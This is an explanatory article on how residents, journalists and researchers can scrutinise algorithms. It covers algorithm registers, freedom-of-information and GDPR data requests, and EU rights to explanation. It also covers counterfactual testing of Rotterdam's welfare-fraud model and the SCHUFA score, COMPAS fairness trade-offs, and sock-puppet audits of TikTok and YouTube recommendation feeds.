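Few residents seem to know that registers exist. In May 2023, Amsterdam's research department invited 200 randomly chosen members of its survey panel to answer questions about algorithms, and 99 did. According to openresearch.amsterdam's *Citizen participation in the use of algorithms by the municipality of Amsterdam*, 94% of respondents had never heard of the city's register, which by the government's account was then about four years old. After reading a short explanation, 39% said they would use it and 45% were unsure. Many still didn't understand what it contained.

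The sample is small, but the margin of error on the 94% is only about five points. People who finish a survey about algorithms are probably more interested in the subject than other residents, so awareness across the city may have been even lower.

The answers also suggest why a better-known register might still attract few visitors. Only 52% of respondents had known that the city used algorithms, while 90% wanted to be able to contest a decision made with one. One respondent pointed out that the register would only be useful to someone who already knew that an algorithm was used in their case. A link to the register entry in the decision letter would solve this. From December 2027, the AI Act will require organisations to tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or helps make a decision about them.

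Officials argue that a register is useful even if few residents read it, because filling it in makes the agency examine its own algorithms. Lisette Kalshoven, who leads Amsterdam's digital rights team, told Digital Government that openness about an algorithm pushes an organisation "to stay critical" and keep checking that it complies with the law. Suzie Kewal of the interior ministry called registration a starting point for asking whether an agency has done its impact assessment in time, or should stop using a system. A register also gives regulators a list of algorithms to work from.

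Bagchi's results only partly fit this argument. Amsterdam and Utrecht had the longest lists, released by far the most assessments and volunteered information on systems she hadn't asked about. But good record-keeping makes it easier both to fill in a register and to answer a request, so the register may not be the cause. Tilburg had registered 13 algorithms but had no impact assessments to show her. Nijmegen was the only city to send its documents on time, though it had registered no algorithms. And Amsterdam still hadn't finished its assessment of DIAfragma after using it for three years, even though it had a public entry to fill in.

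A register can also help residents who never open it, if journalists and campaigners read it. Bagchi used it to see what the cities had disclosed before she requested what they had left out.

### Requesting the documents

When an entry is missing or lacks detail, residents can make a freedom-of-information request, as Bagchi did. The Dutch law, known as the Woo, covers only documents that already exist, so a request for "a list of all your algorithms" will fail if nobody has made such a list. Naming a system and the documents that probably go with it works better. Someone curious about DIAfragma could ask for the draft data protection assessment, the privacy officer's advice on it, any evaluation since July 2022 and any contract with a supplier.

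A Dutch public body has four weeks to decide on a request and may take two more. In practice it often takes longer. In a 2024 study by the association of Dutch municipalities, only 18% of municipalities handled every request on time. Bits of Freedom sent a request to Gemeente Utrecht on 19 March 2025. According to a letter from the city, it first took the two extra weeks because the request seemed complicated, then missed that deadline because the search took longer than expected. In late April it announced a further delay so that interested parties could comment.

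If the deadline passes, the requester can send a notice of default and then go to court. Rotterdam did not answer Bagchi's notice. She took no legal action, and later found that the city had put some documents online without telling her.

The documents may arrive with parts blacked out. Utrecht hid part of an assessment of software that helps it act against rogue property owners, removing the legal basis on which the police process criminal records. The city also kept its methods vague so owners could not adapt to them. That is a fair reason to hide the warning signs officials look for, but it is hard to see how a landlord could exploit a reference to a law. A city can also withhold business information that a supplier gave it in confidence, which limits what residents can learn about purchased software.

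Requests can nevertheless go a long way. Reporters obtained Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model itself and could then test it on invented cases.

### Requesting your own data

Freedom-of-information laws don't cover most private companies, and requests made under them reveal little about what a system holds on one person. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, anyone can ask a company or public body for a copy of their personal data. The organisation must also explain why it uses the data, where they came from, who received them and how long it will keep them. The request is normally free, and the organisation has one month to answer, or up to three if the request is complex.

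General requests tend to get general answers, so it helps to use the names in a register entry. An Amsterdam pensioner who never received a letter about free transport could ask for everything DIAfragma holds on them, including their income, household and group. If the answer still lists a partner who moved out two years ago, the pensioner can have the record corrected and apply for the scheme immediately. The pensioner can complain to the data protection authority if the city refuses to answer.

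A data request may fail because the organisation has already deleted the result, so it makes sense to send one soon after a decision. Bagchi argues that cities should keep an algorithm's output long enough for people to see how it classified them, but not so long that an old suspicion continues to affect them.

### Requesting an explanation

Data alone may not show why an application was rejected. The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when software makes a decision on its own that has legal or similarly serious effects. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22) in February 2025.

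A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer a poor risk. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained the rating properly. The city of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce that judgment, decided that Dun & Bradstreet had done enough, and the customer's challenge eventually reached the EU Court of Justice.

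The Court held that the company must explain which procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data to reach the result. A complicated formula or a description of every step in the calculation would not be enough, because an ordinary person could not understand it. The judges suggested telling people how different data would have changed the outcome. For example, a lender might tell an applicant that they would have passed with one missed payment instead of three.

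Companies often refuse such requests by citing trade secrets. Under the ruling, a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the customer's. The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that normally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. But the authority or court can still decide to keep the formula or the weight of each factor secret, in which case the customer has to rely on its reading of the evidence.

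The right also applies only when software makes the decision alone. The Court softened this condition in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, ruling that a score counts as a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. But if city officials investigate a flagged case themselves, the city can still argue that the software did not make the decision. Pensioners whom DIAfragma overlooks receive no decision to ask about.

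Dutch residents can also use ordinary administrative law. As Verboeket and van den Brink explain, Dutch courts have ruled since 2017 that public bodies must disclose, without being asked, the data and assumptions behind fully or partly automated decisions. People can demand further data they need for an appeal, although a public body may keep documents confidential for compelling reasons. A benefit claimant may therefore learn more by objecting to the decision than by writing a separate letter about the algorithm. The deadline for objecting is usually six weeks.

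Article 86 of the AI Act will give people across the EU a right to an explanation even when a human makes the final decision. It applies if the decision is based on the output of a listed high-risk system, has legal or similarly significant effects, and is one the person believes harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right will be of little use before December 2027 because it depends on the high-risk classification. It does not cover systems that run critical infrastructure, and other laws can restrict it.

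Article 86 has no rule on trade secrets, so courts will probably have to strike a balance like the one in the Austrian case. This may be easier under Article 86, because an organisation can describe the main elements of a decision without publishing a formula. A bank that rents its scoring model may not know the formula, but it should be able to tell an applicant that the score led to the refusal and that two missed payments had lowered it.

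## Testing a decision system with invented cases in a simulator

In the Austrian credit case, the judges suggested telling people how different data would have changed their result. With a simulator, people can find this out for themselves:

1. Invent a person who could exist, and fill in every field.
2. Run the simulator, and save the inputs and the result.
3. Change one input, run it again and write down the difference.
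4. Change the input back and check that the old result returns.
5. Repeat the test on several quite different people.

The invented cases have to be identical except for the detail being tested, like the matched résumés that researchers send to employers. An employer may treat two résumés differently by chance, but a fixed formula, unlike a chatbot, always gives the same result for the same case.

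How much a test reveals depends on what the simulator runs. Some simulators run the real model, while others run a reconstruction of a model that its owner keeps secret. Teaching tools explain a principle and can't predict anyone's result.

### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to help decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to check for fraud. The model turned 315 pieces of information, including age, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance, into a score between 0 and 1. Each year, officials investigated the roughly 1,000 people with the highest scores. Some only had to show documents such as bank statements, but investigators visited others at home and reportedly counted their toothbrushes.

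The newsroom Lighthouse Reports investigated the model with *WIRED* magazine. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023), reporters made more than 100 information requests in a dozen countries, and Rotterdam was the only city willing to share its code. The city later released the model as well, when it faced possible court action.

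Rotterdam refused to release the data it had used to train the model, citing privacy, and sent charts instead. But Braun, Constantaras and colleagues found the data in the charts' source code, as they explain in *Suspicion Machines Methodology*. The records contained no names or postcodes. The city said the disclosure should not have happened and asked the reporters to delete the data, which they had decided to keep until publication.

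Lighthouse Reports also put a page online where anyone can fill in the 315 fields and get a score. The page runs the city's own model, although Lighthouse Reports calls the page a "reconstruction".

The model consists of 500 decision trees. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no checks, such as whether the person has lived at their address for less than 4,550 days, and ends in a number. The model combines the 500 numbers into a score. A small change to an input won't change the score if it doesn't cross a threshold in any of the checks. A tester who adds 100 days at the address and sees no change should try adding 1,000 before concluding that the input doesn't matter.

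The reporters changed one input at a time across the whole training set, about 12,700 people. In one copy of the data they made everyone a man, in another they made everyone a woman, and they scored both. The women were 1.25 times as likely to land in the high-risk group. Age mattered more, and changing it alone could move the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with younger people scoring higher. When the reporters changed several inputs together, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be in the high-risk group as a single Dutch man.

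These results show how the model used its inputs, but not whether it was wrong more often about some groups. The reporters could not check this because the city withheld information on who in the data had actually broken the rules. If young people break the rules more often, an accurate model will give them higher scores. However, the records may also show more violations among groups that the city had investigated more.

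Rotterdam had already stopped using the model in 2021, so the investigation cannot have been the reason. *WIRED*'s account, on the website of the Rainforest Journalism Fund, attributes the pause to criticism from government-backed auditors, who had found that residents couldn't tell whether the algorithm had flagged them and that some of the data could bias its results. The city told the reporters that it had reached similar conclusions in its own tests and had changed the inputs four times before giving up. It also acknowledged that Dutch language skills were an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background. It was working on a new model but declined to share details.

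### Germany's SCHUFA score

SCHUFA, the German credit agency, long kept its formula secret. Its earlier simulator asked seven questions and returned a "rough" credit rating. SCHUFA explained that visitors could then change one answer, such as the one about moving house, and recalculate. The simulator was a simple reconstruction, close to a teaching tool. Visitors could see whether an answer helped or hurt their rating, but not by how many points. Basic Thinking (2022), a German technology site, complained that the simulator was superficial.

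The score that SCHUFA introduced on 17 March 2026 is different. SCHUFA now awards points for twelve criteria and adds them up to a score between 100 and 999, which consumers and companies both see. Because the points are public, anyone can work out an invented person's score on paper with the real rule, and a reconstruction is no longer necessary. SCHUFA also offers a tool that explains the calculation with people's own data. Jäger (2026), in *Neuerungen bei der Schufa*, lists all twelve criteria, including these five:

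| Criterion | Fewest points | Most points |
|---|---|---|
| Payment problems | 100 (just settled) | 264 (none) |
| Time at current address | 0 (up to seven months) | 94 (20 years or more) |
| Enquiries and new contracts for bank accounts and credit cards in the past year | 0 (three or more) | 117 |
| Longest remaining term of any instalment loan | 0 (more than six years) | 61 (up to three years, or no loan) |
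| Mortgage | 0 (none) | 55 (has one) |

Someone who moves after 20 years at the same address loses 94 points from their SCHUFA score, whatever else is in their file. Because the score is a sum of points, one comparison is enough to measure the effect of an input. But SCHUFA calculates no score for someone with an unpaid debt on record.

People still complain about their scores even though the formula is published. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations, describes people whose rating fell when the new system arrived although their finances hadn't changed. One man had more than €300,000 available and no debts, and thought his score of 695 points was unfair. The list of criteria shows why his savings didn't help, since none of the twelve measures savings. The cases were unusually striking ones written up by advice centres, so they don't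 show how common such problems are.

People can also use the points table to look for mistakes in their own files. If they enter the correct dates and get a different total from SCHUFA's, SCHUFA may hold a wrong date. Correcting it may take effort. When one person in the vzbv report wanted SCHUFA to change how long they had lived at their address, SCHUFA asked for an official certificate that they would have to pay for.

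### The courtroom game

In 2019, *MIT Technology Review* published *Can you make AI fairer than a judge?*, a teaching game by Karen Hao and Jonathan Stray. It uses the risk scores that COMPAS, a program used in American courts, gave to real defendants in Florida. Players move the cut-off score above which a court would keep people in jail before trial, but they can't change a defendant's age or criminal record. The game shows how many people the court would jail needlessly and how many it would release who were later arrested again.

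The game then separates Black and white defendants. With the same cut-off for everyone, the court needlessly jails a larger share of the Black defendants. The news organisation ProPublica had found this pattern in the COMPAS data, where Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly labelled high-risk. Players can even out the error rates by giving each group its own cut-off, but then the court treats two people with the same score differently because of their race.

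To see where the conflict comes from, suppose that in each of two groups of 100 people, 60% of those with a high score and 20% of those with a low score are arrested again.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 75 | 25 |
| Low score | 25 | 75 |
| Arrested again | 50 | 30 |
| Not arrested again | 50 | 70 |
| High score but not arrested again | 30 of 50 (60%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |

A high score carries the same chance of re-arrest in both groups. But among people who were not re-arrested, 60% of group A had a high score, compared with 14% of group B. When two groups have different re-arrest rates, no imperfect score can carry the same chance of re-arrest in both and also produce equal rates of false alarms and missed cases. Better programming can't remove this conflict, so somebody has to decide which kind of fairness matters more. Re-arrest rates also depend partly on where the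 police patrol and whom they stop, so a difference between groups may not reflect a difference in behaviour.

### Why one comparison isn't enough

Most scores are less simple than SCHUFA's new one. Many lenders use logistic regression, a formula that adds up the inputs and then converts the total into a probability. The total is called the log-odds, written *z*, and the conversion is:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

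Suppose a lender's formula adds 0.7 to an applicant's log-odds of not repaying if the applicant has missed a payment. A tester tries the formula on two invented applicants, Ana and Ben.

| | Log-odds | Risk | Log-odds after a missed payment | Risk after a missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | −1.0 | 27% | −0.3 | 43% |
| Ben | −3.0 | 4.7% | −2.3 | 9.1% |

Ana's risk rises by about 16 percentage points and Ben's by about four, but Ben's risk nearly doubles while Ana's grows by a little more than half. A tester who tried only Ana might report that a missed payment adds 16 points to an applicant's risk, which would be far too high for Ben. The formula makes the same change for both applicants, since adding 0.7 to the log-odds always doubles the odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't).

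In a model made of decision trees, the effect of changing one input can also depend on the others. In Rotterdam's model, changing the gender from male to female raised the average score by 0.018 for people with children and 0.022 for people without.

Whether the missed payment changes the decision depends on the cut-off. If the lender refuses everyone whose risk is above 40%, Ana loses her loan because of the missed payment, but Ben still gets his. At a cut-off of 8%, Ben loses his loan and Ana would have been refused anyway. At 50%, both still get their loans, so a simulator that showed only "yes" or "no" would make the missed payment look harmless. Testers should therefore record the score whenever they can see it, and include some people close to the cut-off.

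Rotterdam's cut-off score also varied. The city looked at roughly the top 10% of its list, so whether a person was investigated depended on everyone else's scores. Someone could get the same score two years in a row and be above the cut-off in only one of them.

### Inputs that stand in for others

A model can disadvantage a group even if group membership isn't one of its inputs. Amsterdam built a welfare model with 15 inputs, and Lighthouse Reports found that none of them explicitly referred to gender or racial background. A tester couldn't switch an applicant from man to woman in a simulator of that model, but women might still get different scores if they differed from men on those inputs.

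Even when the obvious input exists, changing it alone may reveal only part of the difference between groups. In Rotterdam's training data, parents appeared in the high-risk group about 1.7 times as often as expected from their share of the data. When Braun and colleagues turned everyone into a parent of one child and changed nothing else, the figure was only 1.09. Most of the difference came from other traits that parents tended to share, such as having been in a relationship. A tester who changed only the parenthood input might conclude that being a parent hardly mattered, even though the city's list had far more parents near the top than chance would explain.

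The pattern was reversed for gender. Women's scores in the data were on average 0.01 higher than men's, but changing only the gender from male to female raised the score by almost 0.02. Other inputs partly offset this penalty, perhaps because the women spoke better Dutch.

A tester checking how a system treats a group should therefore also change the inputs that usually go with being in that group. This requires knowing something about the people in it. Before inventing their typical cases, the reporters interviewed more than a dozen people who had been through fraud investigations. One invented case was a struggling single mother with two children, a long past relationship and months of money problems.

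### A planted fault in a search engine

A one-change test only works if the tester has an idea of what to change. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues, 2026) describes three workshops, each two and a half hours long, in which people without special training looked for faults in a search engine the researchers had built. The researchers recruited the 21 participants on a university campus, and most were students and young professionals.

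The search engine used a copy of Wikipedia and had two ways of ranking articles. One matched the words of the query, and the other used a neural network to match its meaning. Participants first searched for "famous doctor" with each. The word-matching version did badly. The neural version returned sensible biographies and got a perfect score on a standard measure of relevance.

Participants nevertheless noticed that the neural version's famous doctors were mostly men and mostly European, and asked how it measured fame. They could then switch between the two versions, filter the results and turn on an automatic "fairness" setting. These controls helped them see patterns, but one participant compared the filters to "adding tape" to a problem that had started much earlier.

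In the last task, the researchers planted a single manipulation by adding the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to the title and preview text of Helen Keaney's biography, which normally came 17th in a search for the painkiller Tylenol. The neural network is vulnerable to this trick, so the article rose into the top five. They showed only five results to make the odd one easier to spot.

Participants largely accepted the list as genuine. They became suspicious only after the workshop leaders told them several times to look more closely at individual results. One participant then pointed out that Keaney's preview text read strangely and kept mentioning Tylenol. Rezk and colleagues think the neural version's good results earlier in the session had made people less critical.

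This explanation is plausible, but the workshops can't confirm it, because no group tried the last task without the earlier ones. They also can't show how often the public would catch such tricks, because there was only one planted fault, or whether specialists would do better, because no experts attempted the same task. A simulator might have helped people who already suspected something. If they had deleted the added words and searched again, Keaney would have dropped back to 17th.

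### How simulators mislead

A simulator may accept a person who couldn't exist. Braun and colleagues found more than 130 rules linking the Rotterdam model's inputs. For example, a parent must have at least one child. A form that lets a tester tick "parent" and enter zero children will still return a score, but that score can't apply to any real person. Other combinations are possible but rare, such as someone over 60 with a small child. The model had little data on such people, so its scores for them are closer to guesses. Its scores for young people are too, because only 52 people in the training data were under 27, even though age was the model's most important input.

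Testers should change linked inputs together and count them as one change. For example, someone in Germany who takes out a first instalment loan with seven years to run loses 61 points from their SCHUFA credit score because of the loan's length. They also lose the nine points that SCHUFA gives people with no such loan, and probably some more for having borrowed within the past year. A tester who changed only the loan's term would underestimate how much the loan lowers the score.

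A simulator may also run a model that no longer matches the one in use. Rotterdam retrained its model every year, and the reporters obtained the version from 2020 and 2021. Only 70% of its inputs were the same as in the version from 2017 and 2018, so someone the city investigated in 2018 can't reliably use the public page to find out why.

Germany has the opposite problem, because people can already calculate a score that many companies don't yet use. Jäger reports that only about a quarter of SCHUFA's business partners were due to use the new score at first, and half by the end of 2026. She expected banks to wait until 2028. According to SCHUFA, enquiries make up 40% of the old score for banks but about 20% of the new one. Someone who has applied for several credit cards may therefore calculate a respectable new score and still be refused by a bank that uses the old one. After a refusal,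 it makes sense to ask the bank which score it used.

Even a correct score may not determine the decision. SCHUFA says it can't tell people which score will get them a contract, because each company decides for itself and may also consider income, occupation and its own scoring system. Rotterdam also chose people at random or because they fitted the theme of a particular investigation, so someone with a low score could still get a letter. Once a person was under investigation, the result depended on what officials asked for and how they judged the answers, so changing the 315 fields can't show whether an official would have forgiven a missing bank statement.

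## Testing a recommendation feed with invented accounts

A simulator gives the tester a field for every input, but a recommendation feed works mostly from behaviour, such as which videos an account has watched to the end or skipped. To change one input, a tester has to open several accounts and make them behave differently in only one respect. This is called a sock-puppet audit. TikTok's "For You" feed suits this method because the algorithm chooses almost everything in it.

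### The procedure

Suppose a parents' group suspects that TikTok shows betting videos to young men who like football. It could test this in seven steps:

1. Choose a question that counting can answer, such as "Do new accounts that watch football get a larger share of betting videos than new accounts that watch cooking?" A common mistake is to look at the feeds first and decide afterwards what to count. Among thousands of videos, some difference between the groups will nearly always turn up by chance.
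2. Write the personas, the invented people behind the accounts. Here they could all be 22-year-old men who differ only in their hobby. If the cook were a 40-year-old woman, the group couldn't tell whether a difference came from hobby, age or gender.
3. Keep everything else the same, including the model of phone, the town and the hours of use. Timing is easy to get wrong. Betting videos may be more common on match days, so the group shouldn't run its football accounts on Saturday and its cooking accounts on Monday.
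4. Train the accounts. The group has to choose which videos they watch, how many, and whether they also like videos and follow creators. If the football accounts watch 200 videos and the cooking accounts only 50, the comparison is unfair.
5. Record what the feed shows, with a fixed rule for how long to watch each video. A tester who lingers on a betting video to write down its title may signal interest in betting. A screen recording avoids this.
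6. Label the videos. The group should decide in advance whether a match clip counts if the players have a bookmaker's logo on their shirts. People who know which account a video came from may see betting where they expect it, so somebody should shuffle the videos first.
7. Compare the results with controls, which are accounts that scroll in the same way but had no training. Without them, the group can't separate the effect of training from what TikTok shows every new user. Each group also needs several accounts, because even accounts with identical histories get different videos.

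### A partisan gap on TikTok

*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether TikTok treated supporters of the two main American parties alike. Each week from the end of April 2024 until the November election, the researchers opened 21 accounts on 21 phones of the same model. The invented owners were all aged 22 to 24. To cover a Democratic state, a Republican state and a swing state, the researchers made the phones appear to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. They wiped every phone before the next week's run.

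Each partisan account first watched up to 400 videos from channels that supported one party, for a minute each. The researchers had paired Democratic and Republican channels with similar numbers of followers and likes, so that neither group trained on more popular material. After a one-day break, the account watched ten videos an hour from TikTok's recommendations, for up to ten seconds each, for the rest of the week. Neutral accounts, which the team ran only in Georgia, skipped the training.

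Only 323 of 567 runs produced enough data. In Springer Nature Research Communities' *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, the team recalls that its Texas phones lost their connection when nobody was available to fix them. TikTok also suspended some accounts. The team had planned to require 500 recommended videos per account, but lowered the minimum to 150 because the accounts watched fewer than expected.

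The accounts received more than 280,000 recommendations. The researchers analysed those with an English transcript, about a quarter of the total. Three language models classified each video by whether it was political and which party it supported or attacked, and the researchers used the majority label. Three politics students labelled 500 transcripts as a check. A video that attacked either the Democrats or the Republicans counted as aligned with the other party.

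Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content favouring their own side than Democratic accounts did, while Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content favouring the other side. These figures are probably percentage points rather than relative increases, because they add up to roughly the overall skew of 20 points in the paper.

Most of the difference in opposing content came from videos attacking the account's own party. Democratic accounts saw anti-Democratic videos 14.2% of the time, while Republican accounts saw anti-Republican videos 5.8% of the time. Videos praising the other party were rare for both, at 2.9% and 2.3%.

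To test whether the feed favoured Republican videos simply because they were more popular, the researchers simulated dozens of feeds that picked videos by likes, comments, views, followers or a combination of these. None came close to the actual skew, and many leaned Democratic. Republican videos did lead on a combined measure of popularity, but their lead would have had to be 9.4 times as large to explain the result.

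Other explanations are possible. TikTok has data on how long people watch each video, which outsiders can't see. Creators may also have made more attacks on Democrats than on Republicans. Ibrahim and colleagues say their data can't establish the cause.

The choice of channels used to train the accounts may have affected the results. Eight of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to officeholders, while the Republican channels more often belonged to independent creators. People who watch a senator's channel may have different tastes from people who watch an independent commentator, and TikTok may have treated the accounts differently for that reason. Matching the channels by followers and likes doesn't remove this difference. The researchers could have measured its effect by training extra accounts on independent creators from both parties.

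The team also surveyed 1,008 American TikTok users. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to report that their feeds had moved towards their own party. This fits the audit, but the questions covered the period from March 2024 until after the election, which the Republicans won.

Dolan (2026), in *TikTok disproportionately served anti-Democratic videos during the 2024 election, study finds*, quotes the researchers' caveats. They measured what the accounts saw and can't say whether it changed anyone's vote, and they don't claim that TikTok favoured Republicans on purpose. The same team found a left-leaning skew on YouTube in 2023, so its audits don't always find a skew in the same political direction.

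### How quickly a feed adapts

A tester who stops after 50 videos may conclude that training has no effect, when the feed hasn't adapted yet. Baumann, Arora and colleagues measured how long the feed takes to adapt in *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025, later published in *EPJ Data Science*, 2026). They used 42 automated accounts set up to show interest in video games, food or both.

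A language model read each video's description and hashtags. If the topic matched, the account watched the video again, liked it and followed its creator. Otherwise it moved on after 5–10% of the video. Most accounts ran for about a week in the summer of 2024 and watched around 3,000 videos.

| Interest | Average number of videos before the feed adapted | Matching videos over the whole run |
|---|---|---|
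| Gaming | 66 | 67% |
| Food | 140 | 52% |
| Both | 93 | 67% |

The feed usually adapted within 200 videos, which took about an hour and a half to watch. Baumann and colleagues suggest that gaming videos may be easier for TikTok to recognise, but they couldn't test this. A group that compares two hobbies should therefore record well over 200 videos per account, or it may find a difference only because the feed recognised one hobby sooner.

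TikTok detected and removed the neutral accounts, so the study had no ordinary controls. As one substitute, the researchers compared gaming accounts with food accounts. Food videos made up less than 4% of the feed in several of the gaming runs, compared with 52% for the food accounts. The parents' group could use the same comparison if it lost its untrained accounts. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of training, because a feed full of gaming videos has less room for food than a new user's feed would.

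### Copying an account to test one action

Two accounts trained the same way soon have different viewing histories, because TikTok recommends different videos to each. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, solved this by "cloning" accounts. They recorded the messages that the TikTok app sent about one account's viewing, altered them so they seemed to come from a new account, and resent them. TikTok then treated the new account as if it had watched the same videos.

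To check the method, the researchers made four clones of an account that had watched cooking videos. They fetched the next 200 recommendations for each account without playing any of them, since watching or skipping would have changed the feed. The original and its clones received similar numbers of cooking videos, while three new accounts received far fewer.

Clones let researchers test what a single action changes. In one experiment, two clones of a cooking account kept watching cooking videos, two skipped them, and two watched them and then pressed "Not Interested". Over each account's next 200 videos, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for those that kept watching, 16% for those that skipped and 4.75% for those that pressed the button. TikTok users may not know about the button, which they can reach only through the "Share" menu or by holding a finger on the video.

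Kaplan and colleagues then ran 15 larger experiments, five each on cooking, fitness and sports betting. In ten of them, "Not Interested" reduced unwanted videos significantly more than skipping did. In the other five, there was no clear difference.

Next, some accounts started watching the unwanted topic again. Of the 15 that had skipped it, 11 received significantly more of it than a clone that continued to skip. The same happened to five of the 15 accounts that had used the button. The researchers call this a "relapse", but it doesn't prove that the old interest still affected TikTok's recommendations, since any account tends to get more of what it watches. To test that, they would have needed to compare these accounts with new ones that began watching the topic at the same time.

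### Why audits disagree

Some earlier audits of YouTube found that it steered viewers towards popular mainstream videos, while others found that it led them to obscure and extreme ones. *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems* (Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand, 2024) examined whether the choice of method could produce such contradictions.

They trained accounts on 32 videos about subjects such as the flat earth. Some accounts watched obscure videos that promoted these ideas, and others watched popular videos on the same subjects. Each account then opened one starting video, either an obscure one with 7,100 views or a popular one with more than 3.8 million. From there it followed YouTube's recommendations for ten steps.

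The starting video affected the recommendations far more than the 32 training videos did, because YouTube gave most weight to what the account had just watched. Two teams could therefore train their accounts identically but report opposite results because they started from different videos. Auditors of YouTube should use several starting videos and list them.

Chandio and colleagues also found that testers can spend less money on testing YouTube without losing much accuracy. They can use a separate browser profile for each persona instead of a registered account, and they don't need to play every training video to the end. Stopping videos early may not be suitable on TikTok, where watch time is an important signal.

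Differences in method also make the TikTok studies hard to compare. In Baumann and colleagues' study, the feeds of food accounts took an average of 140 videos to adapt. After 200 videos, Kaplan and colleagues' cooking account had received 89 about cooking. But that account had first searched for cooking and watched 25 of the results. It also used the phone app, while Baumann and colleagues' food accounts used a web browser.

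Platforms also change. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) describes an attempt to repeat earlier audits three years later. The attempt took about nine months of work spread over five calendar months, and the results had changed significantly. Data obtained under the GDPR also suggested that TikTok had ignored some of the accounts' explicit actions. A tester whose likes seem to have no effect can request the account's data to see whether TikTok recorded them.

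A more basic objection is that bots don't behave like people. Ibrahim and colleagues' accounts watched every recommended video for up to ten seconds, whether it praised their party or attacked it. A real Democrat might swipe past an attack at once and be shown fewer, or watch it angrily to the end and be shown more. The partisan gap therefore reflects what TikTok shows a new and rather passive user.

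Researchers make bots behave identically so that users' habits can't explain a difference between feeds. Records from real users are more realistic but lack this control. The two kinds of evidence can also differ without either being wrong. Kaplan and colleagues point out that "Not Interested" can measurably reduce unwanted videos and still disappoint users who expected them to disappear.

### How much 20 accounts can prove

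Suppose a group runs 20 accounts and records 500 videos from each. The resulting 10,000 videos are not independent pieces of evidence, because videos in the same feed tend to be alike. If TikTok happens to show one account a betting video early on and the account watches it, more may follow.

Statisticians measure this similarity with the within-account correlation. At 0, two videos from the same account are no more alike than two from different accounts. At 1, every account sees only one kind of video. The number of independent videos that the sample is worth is:

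total videos / (1 + (videos per account − 1) × correlation)

With a correlation of 0.05, this gives:

10,000 / (1 + 499 × 0.05) = 10,000 / 25.95 ≈ 385

Suppose ten of the accounts follow football and ten follow cooking, and betting makes up 34% of the football feeds and 30% of the cooking feeds. If the group treats all 10,000 videos as independent, it will calculate that a gap this large would arise by chance only about once in 50,000 tries. With the correct sample size of 385, it would arise by chance about 40% of the time, so the gap is almost no evidence that the football accounts are shown more betting.

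Recording more videos from the same accounts hardly helps, but adding accounts does:

| Accounts | Videos per account | Total videos | Worth about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 385 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 393 |
| 40 | 250 | 10,000 | 743 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,681 |

The last row has a drawback, since many feeds won't have adapted after only 100 videos. Testers can avoid the formula by calculating one percentage for each account. With 20 accounts, anyone can then see whether the percentages for the two groups of accounts overlap.

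Ibrahim and colleagues allowed for similarity within accounts and within weeks in their main statistical model, but Kaplan and colleagues treated 400 videos from two accounts as 400 independent observations in their first cooking experiment. If videos from the same account had a correlation of 0.05, the 400 would provide only as much information as about 37 independent videos. The effect of "Not Interested" would still be clear, but the effect of skipping could be due to chance. The true correlation may be lower, because the cloned accounts started with the same history. The 15 later experiments are stronger evidence, since unwanted videos declined over time in all of them, whether the accounts skipped or used the button.

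### What people can do without programming

Ten friends with a phone each could run the football test by hand. They would open new accounts, refuse the app access to their contacts and skip its question about interests. They could toss a coin or draw lots to decide who plays the football fan. Everyone would then follow the same written rules at the same hours and record 300 videos after training, which takes a few evenings. It's better to borrow or reset spare phones than to add a second account to a phone in daily use, because the app may link the two accounts.

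With a correlation of 0.05, the ten accounts' 3,000 videos would provide about as much information as 188 independent ones, and the margin of error on the difference between the two groups could reach 14 percentage points. The test could still detect large effects. In Kaplan and colleagues' study, an account trained on sports betting received 89 betting videos out of 200, while an untrained account received three. But ten accounts would probably miss a gap the size of the partisan one, especially since only some of the videos in a feed are political.

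The friends could also test the "Not Interested" button by hand. They would all train their accounts on one topic, then half would press the button on videos about it while the others skipped them. They couldn't give their accounts identical histories, because cloning an account requires people who can take apart the app's code and imitate its messages. Running hundreds of accounts or making phones appear to be in another state also takes technical skill. Baumann and colleagues planned to publish their code, but warned that TikTok's frequent updates could stop it working.

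The platform may remove any of these accounts during the test. *TikTok US shares Q2 account enforcement data* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the company removed more than 14 million fake accounts in one quarter and blocked nearly 65 million spam accounts before they opened. Platforms' terms of service often forbid invented accounts, even those run by hand. Testers should report how many accounts they lost from each group. If TikTok removes mostly untrained accounts, as it did in Baumann and colleagues' test, the remaining accounts may no longer allow a fair comparison.

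TheirTube, a website that the designer Tomo Kihara launched in 2020, let people see what YouTube recommended to invented accounts without creating any themselves. It showed the YouTube home pages of six personas, including a conspiracy theorist, a climate change denier and a "prepper" preparing for disaster. Visitors could see how different two people's recommendations might be, but one account per persona can't show what YouTube typically recommends to such people. It also helps to check the dates of the videos on a site like this, because an old page is weak evidence of what the current algorithm recommends.

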